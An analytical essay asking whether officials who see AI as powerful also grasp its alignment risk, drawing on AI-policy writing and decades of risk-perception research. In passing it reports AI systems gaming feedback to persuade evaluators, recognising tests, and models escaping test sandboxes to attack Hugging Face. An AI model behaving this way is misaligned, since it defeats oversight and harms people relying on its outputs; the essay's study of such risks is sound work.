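# Does understanding a technology's power predict understanding its risks?

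## The question and the argument behind it

Governments and companies increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national and commercial strength. Some AI researchers warn that a very capable AI system could do enormous damage by pursuing aims its makers never intended. People can believe that AI is important without believing in this danger. Many of the people who will decide how to build AI come to the subject because of its importance, so it matters in practice whether believing in that importance tends to lead people to understand the danger.

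US President Donald Trump says AI will decide which country leads. In July 2026, he told CNBC that AI is "much bigger than the internet" and that whichever country is number one will win the race, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He allowed that AI needs some guard rails but wanted to "do as little as possible". His tone had hardened by September. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters story, describes posts in which he insisted that the United States could not afford to lose to China and called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX".

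If we know only that an official thinks AI decides which state leads, should we expect that official to worry about AI slipping out of its makers' control, now or eventually? One president's posts show that a politician can express that belief and dismiss that worry in the same week. But they can't answer the question, because they are public statements made with voters and rivals in mind and so are a poor guide to private belief.

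### Power, benefit and kinds of risk

*Power* means what a technology can do, whether or not anyone welcomes it. *Strategic value* is the advantage that this power gives a state or company over its rivals. A technology can lose strategic value without losing power. If every navy has the same submarine, it can still sink ships but gives no navy an advantage. *Benefit* is how useful or good people judge a technology to be. A nerve agent has a lot of power but most people see very little benefit in it, while iodised salt is close to the reverse.

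Judging a technology powerful is different from judging it beneficial, although an official who calls AI bigger than the internet probably means both that it can do a lot and that this is good. Much of the research on how people judge technologies measures perceived benefit, and its best-known finding is an inverse relationship, in which people who judge a technology more beneficial tend to judge it less risky. That finding doesn't establish the same relationship for power, and people who judge a technology more powerful may well judge it riskier.

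*Risk* means the probability of a harm together with its severity. *Risk from use* covers harm that occurs because a technology works as its user intends, as when an enemy fires a weapon. *Risk from failure* covers harm that the user did not intend, from accidents, unforeseen effects or loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and add a category of systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise recommends that policymakers analyse misuse and control risk separately.

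An official can focus on one of these and omit the other. The Reuters account of Trump's posts also quotes Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that the hacking abilities of American models threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen clearly takes AI's risks seriously, but the harms in his reported remarks all come from foreign powers whose AI does what they want.

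*Alignment risk*, one kind of risk from failure, is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin stayed in the same place throughout training. When the researchers then moved it, the agent went to the old location instead of to the coin.

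The agent still found its way through the level well. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned the same reward, so no one could tell from its score which it had learned. The difference appeared only when circumstances changed. This is harmless in a game. The worry is about a far more capable system with the same sort of flaw, in charge of something that matters.

### The argument in five premises

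The hopeful view is that leaders who are convinced of AI's power will, given time, come to take alignment risk seriously and deal with it. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Leaders will see AI's power.
2. Seeing that power shows them how severe a failure would be.
3. Seeing the severity leads them to ask how probable a failure is.
4. Asking gives them a sound estimate.
5. A sound estimate leads them to adequate measures.

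Different evidence bears on each. What leaders say and fund shows whether they see a technology's power. Studies in which people rate technologies on several scales, and the history of older technologies such as nuclear weapons, can show whether people who see that power also see how severe the harm could be. Experiments on how people think about frightening outcomes can help show whether recognizing severity leads people to ask about probability, as can records of whether officials who knew how bad an accident would be ever commissioned an estimate. Accident records and experts' track records can show whether estimates were sound, since they allow comparison with what later happened. Cases in which decision makers (the people in government or companies who can decide whether and how to build or use a technology) had a good estimate show what they do with one.

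The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be weak even if each one is fairly likely. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The other 67% is not the chance of disaster, since leaders might adopt good measures for an unrelated reason, such as public anger. Still, there is reason to be suspicious of any argument that goes straight from "leaders will see AI's power" to "leaders will take adequate measures".

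### The argument for hope in 2013

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser discussed a roughly similar argument while he was director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He wanted to know whether the world's elite decision makers could cope with the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people already worried about it. He set out an "argument for hope" for the sake of discussion, without endorsing it. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, but noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details.

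The argument has three steps. First, visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because conceptual insights usually need years of tweaking and because performance in fields like vision, speech and games has mostly risen smoothly. Second, if there are visible signals, elites will probably take safety measures. They dealt with the risk from asteroids, they have put large resources into climate change, and they have a selfish reason to reduce AI risk, which they may not have for cutting emissions. Third, if elites take safety measures, things will go fine, because leaders can find good expert opinion with crude filters such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help with the safety problems of later ones, and arms races can be overcome.

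Compared with the five premises, this version leaves out how leaders would interpret the visible signals. The signals show leaders AI's power, and the argument then moves almost directly to safety measures. But a minister who sees a machine suddenly outperform experts might be as likely to buy more machines as to fund safety research.

Muehlhauser took little comfort from the argument, for three reasons. Elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. Muehlhauser also put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and thought that any safety measures elites did take would probably be insufficient. The doubt about signals has held up least well. Geo News reports that by September 2026 the UN Security Council was about to meet on AI, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed slower development. The other two doubts still apply because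 they concern what leaders do after a warning.

Muehlhauser also remarked in passing that many people who believed AI was around the corner did not take safety very seriously. This bears more directly on the link between power and risk, because if he is right, some of the earliest believers in AI's power did not draw the conclusion that the hopeful view predicts. He gave no figures, though, and those believers were thinking about machines that did not yet exist, which are easier to be relaxed about.

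Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied more optimistically in the comments, and Muehlhauser's follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, reproduces the main points. Sinick had been surprised by how well people avert bad outcomes, such as nuclear war. Sinick argued that an AI catastrophe would threaten people alive today, so it should motivate even those who do not care about the far future. Sinick also argued that information about the danger was becoming more available, and that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational and so are the most likely to notice the problem. When questioned, Sinick helped to fill the gap in the argument by adding that the arguments about AI risk are no harder to follow than those about global warming, and that they would reach politicians through scientists and policy advisers.

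Other commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that a powerful person is skilled at gaining a reputation in a particular field, which is weak evidence of good judgement about AI. The commenter also pointed out that telling people AI is a global catastrophic risk will not move anyone who thinks you can just unplug it. The second objection is better, and I think most readers of the exchange would agree, because even clever, well-informed leaders could believe this and remain unworried.

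Muehlhauser's own answer to the question, in *Elites and AI*, was "probably not". The post also collects other people's opinions, which he warns are not a representative sample. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected that before each hard control problem, people would have faced a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. That is a reason to think estimates of the risk will improve with practice. The economist James Miller thought leaders might race even if they fully understood the danger. If China goes slowly, the United States gains by going fast, and if China goes fast, the United States does not want to come second. China has the same incentives. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, thought by contrast that everybody has a reason to help solve the problem, because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone.

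### Recent versions of the hope

Later writers have tied the hope to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the hopeful view in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*: "Recognizing the power of superintelligence also means recognizing its peril." (Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.) On this view, anyone who misses the peril has not really seen the power. Aschenbrenner had in mind both the risk that people will use AI to annihilate each other and alignment risk, the possibility that an AI's makers cannot fully control it. In the same essay, he accuses people who want AI development to go as fast as possible of trying to deny the risks by denying that human-level AI is coming.

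That offers an easy reply to the example of Trump. When he calls AI bigger than the internet, he may be picturing something like the internet on a larger scale. This reply has some merit, since a person who imagines faster hacking and larger profits has a more limited idea of AI's power than one who imagines machines that can out-plan their owners. But if "really" understanding the power includes understanding the danger, the claim becomes true by definition, and no unworried leader can count as a counterexample. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to measure belief in AI's power separately from belief in its risks.

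Aschenbrenner also forecast how leaders would come to see AI's power. *IV. The Project*, the second-to-last essay, compares the US government's position with the early weeks of Covid, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons. But in this forecast officials mainly recognise the strategic value of "an utterly decisive military technology", and the government builds superintelligence itself. Keeping the AI under control is one of the government project's many jobs, and Aschenbrenner was not confident that it would do this competently.

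Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, ask less of leaders. They list loss of control beside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security, and they expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. They write that the resulting standoff does not require lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". A state has a reason to sabotage its rival whether it fears that the rival will lose control of a powerful AI or keep it, so an official with no notion of alignment risk could still help to stop a dangerous project.

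This works only against other people's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about a state's own project. They argue that officials who cannot bear to fall behind a rival might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their own AI. They add that, without coordination, whether a state hands AI research over entirely to AI systems will depend on how likely it thinks a loss of control is.

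### Probability and severity

A good deal hangs on that probability, then, and power is a less reliable guide to it than one might expect. The usual way to combine the two parts of a risk is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk of loss of control into the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. Knowing a technology's power directly helps in estimating the harm, because a technology that can do more can do more damage, but it only sometimes helps in estimating the probability. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", so an official could learn a great deal about AI's power and still have to estimate the probability, which is harder.

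A hypothetical official thinks an AI failure would do 10 units of harm and gives it a 5% chance, so expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. After briefings on what AI can do, the official thinks a failure would do 100 units of harm. If nothing else changed, expected harm would rise to 5. But the briefings also describe systems that follow instructions better than their predecessors, made by companies with strong reasons to keep a valuable product working, so the official lowers the probability to 0.4%. Expected harm is now 0.004 × 100 = 0.4, below the original 0.5.

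This official understands AI's power better than before and worries less. The arithmetic is correct, because when severity rises tenfold, expected harm still falls if probability falls by more than a factor of ten (here, to below 0.5%). Whether the official should worry less depends on how good the 0.4% estimate is, and the briefings on AI's abilities may not have contained the information needed to make a good one.

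How much we can infer about the probability of harm from a technology's power depends on the technology. A hypothetical bomb that explodes only when its owner orders it to poses no risk from failure, whatever its yield, so someone who knows only the yield misses nothing about that risk. They also know how much harm an enemy could do with the bomb, but they still need to know whether the enemy intends to use it.

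Now suppose a bomb might go off by itself. A bigger yield would make an accidental explosion worse but no more likely. The likelihood depends on switches, wiring and how crews handle the weapon, so a general who knows the exact yield still has to ask an engineer how likely an accident is. Here the hopeful argument depends heavily on its middle premises, that the general thinks to ask and that the engineer knows the answer.

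An AI system may differ from both bombs, because its growing ability can also make it harder to correct. Developers correct a system largely by rewarding the outputs they like. A more capable system can find more ways to earn the reward, including ways the developers reward by mistake, and Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems do exploit feedback more. In one experiment they describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Less able models could not have broken out of supposedly secure testing spaces, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that stores code, as Geo News says OpenAI models did.

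The probability of loss of control depends on more than a system's ability. Bengio and colleagues name two other conditions, a propensity to use that ability against people's intentions and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October 2026, rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on the evidence so far, but tells policymakers to treat this as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". A government that thinks AI decides which state leads has a reason to deploy AI systems with more access and to spend less time on safeguards. Its belief in AI's power can then raise the actual probability of a failure without changing its estimate of that probability.

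With AI, power can affect the probability of harm as well as its severity, but only a person who thinks of AI as an agent is likely to see why. An agent, in this sense, chooses actions to reach a goal and can adjust when somebody gets in the way. A more capable agent has more ways around its overseers. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote, observes that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. A person who thinks of AI as a tool can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, since better tools usually fail less. The invented official reasoned this way when lowering the estimate from 5% to 0.4%, and further briefings on AI's capabilities might only have lowered it more.

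## How experts and laypeople judge the risks of technologies

An official who doesn't know how likely an AI failure is can ask someone who knows the technology, but that helps only if people who know a technology well also judge its risks well. Psychologists have compared experts with laypeople since the 1970s. The evidence that experts judge risks more accurately is surprisingly weak, although most of these psychologists long accepted that they did. The same research does show a good deal about what people mean when they call a technology risky.

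### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Most of these studies use the *psychometric paradigm*, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse the pattern of the ratings. The paradigm is modelled on a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues. The participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

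Participants receive a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, pesticides, surgery and nuclear power. One group ranks the items only by the risk of dying, gives the least risky a 10, and rates the others relative to it, so 20 means twice as risky. A separate group rates the benefits in the same way and is told to ignore the risks. Everybody then says whether each item's current level of risk is acceptable, could be higher, or is too high. If it is too high, they say how many times safer the item would have to be.

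In the last part, everyone rates each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales cover how voluntarily people take on the risk, how soon death comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether a careful person can avoid it. They also cover how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

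The researchers then average the answers. In 2013, nuclear power averaged 5.97 on the scale that runs from killing people singly to killing many at once, and 5.28 on the dread scale. Bicycles averaged 2.33 and 1.61. The averages form a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale, and some of the columns contain much the same information. Hazards that scored high for dread also tended to score high for killing many people at once (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and for being fatal when something goes wrong (0.75). Dread was only weakly related to how well the people exposed were thought to understand the risk, but ratings of their understanding closely matched ratings of how well science understood it (0.85).

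Researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that account for most of the correlations among the columns of such a table. They name each factor by looking at which scales contribute most to it. Two factors were enough in 1978 and again in 2013. *Dread risk* combines catastrophe, fatality and gut-level fear, while *unknown risk* combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. Other studies since 1978 have found much the same pair, including *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), which aimed to help policymakers anticipate how the public would respond to hazards. The scales that make up each factor vary slightly between studies. For example, involuntariness contributed to unknown risk in 1978 but to dread risk in 2013.

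None of the nine scales directly measures a technology's power. The closest is the one for killing many people at once. Its link to dread gives some support to the second step of the hopeful argument, from seeing a technology's power to seeing how severe its failure would be. But a technology can do a great deal without seeming potentially catastrophic. In 2013, electric power had the highest benefit rating of all 30 items and a dread score of only 2.56.

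### Nuclear power and annual deaths

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article from the same line of research, compares how four groups ranked the 30 items. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people, ranked it eighth. Compared with these laypeople, a group of experts thought nuclear power was much less risky, but thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were riskier.

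The experts seem to have interpreted "risk" differently from the laypeople. The researchers collected the best technical estimates they could find of how many people each item killed in a year. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded they were treating "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups, according to figures that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1985 and that Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) cite in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*.

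Laypeople judged risk by more than annual deaths. The researchers could predict the ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from four things: how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in an ordinary year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings of risk had no relation to any of the nine characteristics. Yet when asked about those characteristics, the experts gave much the same answers as laypeople. They agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and potentially catastrophic but did not count this towards its risk.

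The laypeople also imagined very bad accidents. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American technical assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2,000,000 to 1 in any one year with 100 reactors running. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because "prompt" excludes later cancer deaths, but the gap is still large. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the mismatch between nuclear power's perceived risk and its estimated annual deaths to this potential for disaster.

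### What the averages hide

The participants in 2013 gave handguns the highest risk rating, yet on average they thought the present level of risk was about right. Fox-Glassman and Weber convert each answer to a number, where 10 means "should be ten times safer", 1 means "fine as it is" and 0.1 means "could be ten times riskier". They then take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For handguns, the mean was 1.1 among the people who had rated risks and 1.0 among those who had rated benefits. Nearly everyone may have been content, or opinions may have been split. If half of a group had wanted handguns to be ten times safer and the other half would have let them be ten times riskier, the mean would also have been √(10 × 0.1) = 1.

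An average ranking can describe a view that nobody holds. Fox-Glassman and Weber also report how far individuals agreed, using a coefficient that is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For risk, it was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. With 33 people rating risk, 0.37 means that the rankings of any two people had an average correlation of about 0.35, which is real but loose agreement. The fall since 1978 may only reflect a more varied group of participants.

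A worse problem is that averages can mislead us about whether a person who sees a technology's power will also see its risk. Suppose Anna and Ben both give bicycles 2 out of 10 for power and 2 for risk. Anna gives nuclear power 9 for power and 5 for risk, and Ben gives it 7 and 7. Anna thinks nuclear power is more powerful than Ben does, but less risky. Yet the average scores for power and risk are 2 and 2 for bicycles and 8 and 6 for nuclear power, which makes it look as though people who see more power also see more risk.

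The averages show that people consider some technologies both more powerful and riskier than others, but not whether a minister who is unusually impressed by AI will be more worried about it than a colleague who is not. To find that out, researchers need to measure both beliefs in the same people and compare those people with each other. The two studies of the 30 hazards have the same limitation for benefit. Neither found a significant relationship between an item's average risk and its average benefit, but different people rated risk and benefit, so neither study could show whether a person's view of the benefits affects their view of the risks.

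### Hazards without a record of deaths

The experts' judgements closely matched annual deaths, but how well this reflects good judgement depends on where the death figures came from. *Rating the Risks* used counts of known victims for commercial aviation and handguns. For nuclear power, it had to rely on what it describes as "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes". It found no estimate for food colouring and four other items, so its comparison covers only the remaining 25.

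Anyone who measures risk by past deaths must decide how to treat a hazard that hasn't killed anyone yet. They can leave it out, which leaves judgments of it untested. They can record zero deaths, which is right if the technology is safe but far too low if it has avoided deaths only by luck. Or they can use a model's estimate, but then a high correlation with experts' ratings shows only that the experts agree with the modellers. If the model is wrong, experts who make the same mistake will still score well.

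The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of expected deaths depends heavily on the probability its model gives for the worst accident. Multiplying 3,300 deaths by a probability of 1 in 2,000,000 a year gives an expected 0.0017 deaths a year. If the real probability were 1 in 2,000, the expected number would be 1.65, a thousand times higher. It would take a very long time to discover the mistake from experience. Even at 1 in 2,000 a year, the chance of a decade without such an accident is 99.5%, so a decade without one is almost no evidence for the lower probability over the higher one.

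There is no record of deaths from a catastrophic loss of control over AI either, so any estimate of its probability has to come from models, arguments and smaller incidents. Laypeople's sensitivity to newness makes some sense here, because there is decent reason to distrust an estimate when the risk is new and poorly understood. But the estimate could be too high or too low, and people who feared every new technology would be wrong most of the time.

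### Whether experts are more accurate

For years, the main evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than laypeople was that correlation of 0.92, which came from 15 people. Wright and colleagues point out that nobody had told the laypeople that the researchers would compare their ratings with death rates, so a student who gave weight to dread or lack of control was still following the instructions. They also doubt that the 15 had expert knowledge of hazards as different as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The group was also unusual in rating 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any lay group did, whereas in most later studies the experts saw less risk than the public.

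Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Most of the studies did report differences, but Rowe and Wright point out that the experts also differed from the public in age, sex, education and other traits that go with judgements of risk, whatever a person's expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, give an example from a later study of the millennium bug, in which 93% of the computer experts were men, against 63% of the laypeople. Men tend to rate most hazards lower than women do, so sex rather than expertise might explain part of the difference between the two groups.

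The review found little evidence either way on whether experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople, because most of the nine studies had never compared anyone's judgements with what actually happened.

In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tried to compare experts and laypeople more fairly. The experts were life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die, and the laypeople were university students. Because the word "risk" is ambiguous, the researchers instead asked how often people die of a condition and how often people who have the condition die of it. Both groups ranked the conditions roughly correctly, but they overestimated the chances of death and underestimated how much more deadly some conditions are than others. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but no better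 when both groups had to estimate a probability directly.

That is a surprising result for people who judge risks for a living, and Wright and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They argue that experts judge well when the question resembles the ones they deal with at work and when they can learn from their mistakes, which takes good data and regular feedback. American weather forecasters meet both conditions. They see the next day whether it rained, and they are very good at attaching probabilities to their forecasts. Trainers mark underwriters' judgements by how closely they match those of senior colleagues. If an underwriter accepts somebody who dies in the twentieth year of a 25-year policy, the news comes too late for anyone to learn much from it.

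Feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found them no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they have no reason to care. In an earlier review of studies across many professions, Fergus Bolger and George Wright counted six in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly.

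Officials tend to want expert advice most on rare or new hazards, where experts get the least feedback on their judgments. Wright and colleagues suggest that specialists in major nuclear accidents may get none. They also mention BSE, or "mad cow disease", in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts poorly predicted how many people would die from eating infected beef and politicians chose the predictions that would reassure the public. An expert's estimate for such a hazard may give officials a false sense that the matter is settled.

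Experts judge risks better in fields where people make an effort to learn from accidents. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were men from the same academies, which removed most of the differences that had confounded earlier studies, though the pilots were about ten years older. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as a power loss or a bird strike, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred. The average correlation was 0.29 for the pilots and −0.04 for the trainees, so the trainees did no better than guessing.

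Even 0.29 is low, partly because the pilots seem to have considered how deadly an incident would be as well as how often it happened. The comparison also depends on a short list of past events. Lightning strikes, bird strikes and electrical failures all had a recorded frequency of zero, so the pilots scored better by rating all three as less risky than the trainees did. Those lower ratings could still be wrong if the record was too short to include rare events.

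The researchers also gave everyone five scenarios, each with a cautious option and a risky one, such as picking up casualties after a generator had failed. Across the two groups, men with more flying hours chose the risky option more often (a correlation of 0.42). Thomson and colleagues suspect overconfidence, though the pilots' greater age might also play a part, and a skilled pilot can sometimes take a risk that a beginner shouldn't. The pilots knew better which dangers were common, but this did not make them more cautious.

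### Toxicologists and their employers

Experts can also know things about a hazard that the public gets badly wrong. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists know that the harm a chemical does depends on the dose, but many of the residents seemed to divide chemicals into safe and dangerous ones and to expect harm from any contact with the dangerous ones. About 30% of the residents would not dismiss a one-in-ten-million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical as negligible. Toxicologists who are not alarmed by a trace of pesticide on an apple are usually better informed than people who are.

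But the same toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal tests, on which much of their field depends, can predict a chemical's effects on people. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports something similar in Britain, where 312 of the 857 members of the British Toxicology Society answered a questionnaire. Two thirds thought experts could make reasonably accurate numerical estimates of the health risks from chemicals, but only about a third thought that evidence of a chemical causing cancer in animals was a good sign that it would do so in humans. The researchers could not explain how the toxicologists reconciled these two views.

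They also gave the toxicologists real results from four studies of one chemical, in male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence for cancer was in each. A panel of the US National Toxicology Program had already graded the same studies. Only eight of the 312 respondents matched the panel on all four. The panel may have been wrong, but with this much disagreement over the evidence, an official would learn a lot more from consulting ten toxicologists than from consulting one.

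Neil and colleagues also found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The difference was especially large on one question in the American survey. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed that evidence of cancer in animals made it reasonably certain that a chemical would cause cancer in people, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. The British figures were closer together, at 29.7%, 39.3% and 35.2%.

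In Britain, 51.7% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 36.9% of academics. Industry toxicologists' agreement fell when the question mentioned a test that had found cancer. This drop doesn't necessarily reflect commercial interest, because agreement also fell among government toxicologists, from 50.0% to 35.2%, and they had no products to protect. There is also a reasonable scientific explanation, which most of the British toxicologists accepted: animals in these tests receive very high doses, which can cause cancers that ordinary exposure would not.

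Slovic and colleagues warn against attributing too much of the difference between academic and industry toxicologists to their employers. Women made up 38.1% of the academics who replied but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists, and women gave higher ratings than men to nearly every hazard. The groups also did different kinds of work, and people who already think well of chemicals may be more willing to join a chemical company. Whichever explanation is correct, an official who has to rely on experts from the companies that make a technology will hear from people who are less worried than the profession as a whole.

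### Two surveys on nanotechnology

The studies so far mostly suggest that people who know a technology well worry about it less than the public does. Two 2007 surveys on nanotechnology, which is engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, appeared to disagree about this. For *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) described 20 applications of nanotechnology and three other technologies to 375 laypeople and 46 experts in Switzerland. Both groups thought asbestos was much riskier than the nanotechnology applications. Michael Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the laypeople saw significantly higher risks in nanotechnology than the experts did, and that the experts had more trust in government agencies to protect people's health. Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007) stated their result in the title of a short letter,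 *Risks and nanotechnology: the public is more concerned than experts and industry*.

Later that year, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared how 1,015 American adults and 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers answered identically worded questions. The scientists were more hopeful than the public about benefits such as better treatments for disease and a cleaner environment, and less worried about five of the seven possible harms: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. They were more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

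The second survey is stronger. Scheufele and colleagues describe the 46 Swiss experts as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. For their own survey, they started from more than 90,000 publications on nanotechnology and contacted about 1,000 American scientists whose papers other researchers had cited at least five times. About 40% replied. The two results don't really conflict, though, since someone can think that a typical application of nanotechnology carries little risk and still worry more than most people about what nanoparticles do to the lungs. A survey that collects only an overall rating will miss such specific worries.

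As a group, the scientists expected more good from nanotechnology than the public did, but they were also more concerned about two of the seven harms. This doesn't fit the idea that knowing a technology well simply produces enthusiasm that dulls every worry, because the scientists would then have been less concerned about all seven. It also doesn't fit the idea that knowledge makes people more alert to danger in general, which would have made them more concerned about all seven. Scheufele and colleagues compare group percentages, so the hopeful scientists and the worried ones may have been different people. Even so, a field that is optimistic about a technology can be more worried than the public about some of its risks.

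The experts worried about pollution and health effects, areas where scientists and policymakers had complained for some time that too few people were studying the risks of nanotechnology. The press had paid the issue little attention, so the public had not heard much about it. Dietram Scheufele said in Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) that "scientists aren't saying there are problems", but that they didn't know whether there were any.

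The survey's implications for alignment risk are mixed. The scientists, who knew nanotechnology best, worried more than the public about pollution and illness, which are harms that nobody using the technology intends. But they worried less about self-replicating robots, which would also be a failure and are the closest of the seven harms to a technology escaping its makers' control. The scientists may well have been right, since they knew how far anyone was from building such robots. Knowing a technology can dispel a fear as well as create one, and the survey cannot show when that change is justified.

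### Knowing how to build a technology and knowing how it fails

An "expert in nanotechnology" can be a chemist who makes silver particles of a precise size or a toxicologist who studies what those particles do inside a body. One person can learn both fields, but even great skill at making the particles doesn't teach anyone how they cause harm. Scheufele and colleagues' findings are encouraging because so many of the highly cited scientists they studied seem to have noticed that the toxicology was missing.

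In a survey by Siegrist's team, 65% of the companies that responded said they did no risk assessment where nanoparticles were involved, according to Technology Law Source's *New European public perception survey* (2007). The companies presumably knew how to make or use the particles, but most had not gone on to ask how likely the particles were to hurt someone. The third step of the hopeful argument therefore failed here among people who handled the technology at work.

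Feedback explains a good part of the difference. A chemist whose particles clump together finds out the same afternoon. If the particles damage the lungs of the people who handle them, the chemist may not find out for decades, or ever. Years of practice therefore make someone much better at getting a technology to work, but may teach them almost nothing about its rare or delayed failures. Similarly, an AI engineer can test within hours whether a new model writes better code, but can't test what the model would do if it had far more power and nobody could stop it.

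Accident investigations partly solve this problem for helicopter pilots. Thomson and colleagues describe how, after a Turkish army helicopter has an accident, a committee of officers, experienced pilots and technicians goes to the site, takes statements from the survivors, assigns percentages of blame to the pilot, the equipment and the maintenance, and sends a report to every unit. Far more pilots can therefore learn from a rare accident than the few who were there. AI developers could learn in the same way from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, if somebody investigates them properly and other companies can read the report.

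## Why a technology judged beneficial is also judged safe

Most people judge how risky a technology is without ever seeing an accident report. They seem to rely partly on how good they think the technology is, which would explain why they tend to see less risk in technologies they consider more beneficial. If officials judge AI this way, those who expect the most good from it will worry the least, contrary to the hopeful argument.

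### Useful things and dangerous things

A thing's usefulness and its danger are separate facts. Roller blades offer an enjoyable afternoon and carry the risk of a collision with a car, but you can't infer the risk from the benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that across the things people use, benefit and risk should if anything rise together. Something very useful may be dangerous or safe, but something both useless and dangerous is unlikely to stay in use, because governments tend to ban it.

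If four technologies are each scored 1 or 0 for benefit and 1 or 0 for risk, and every combination occurs once, the correlation between benefit and risk is zero. If a government then bans the technology that scores 0 for benefit and 1 for risk, the correlation across the remaining three is 0.5.

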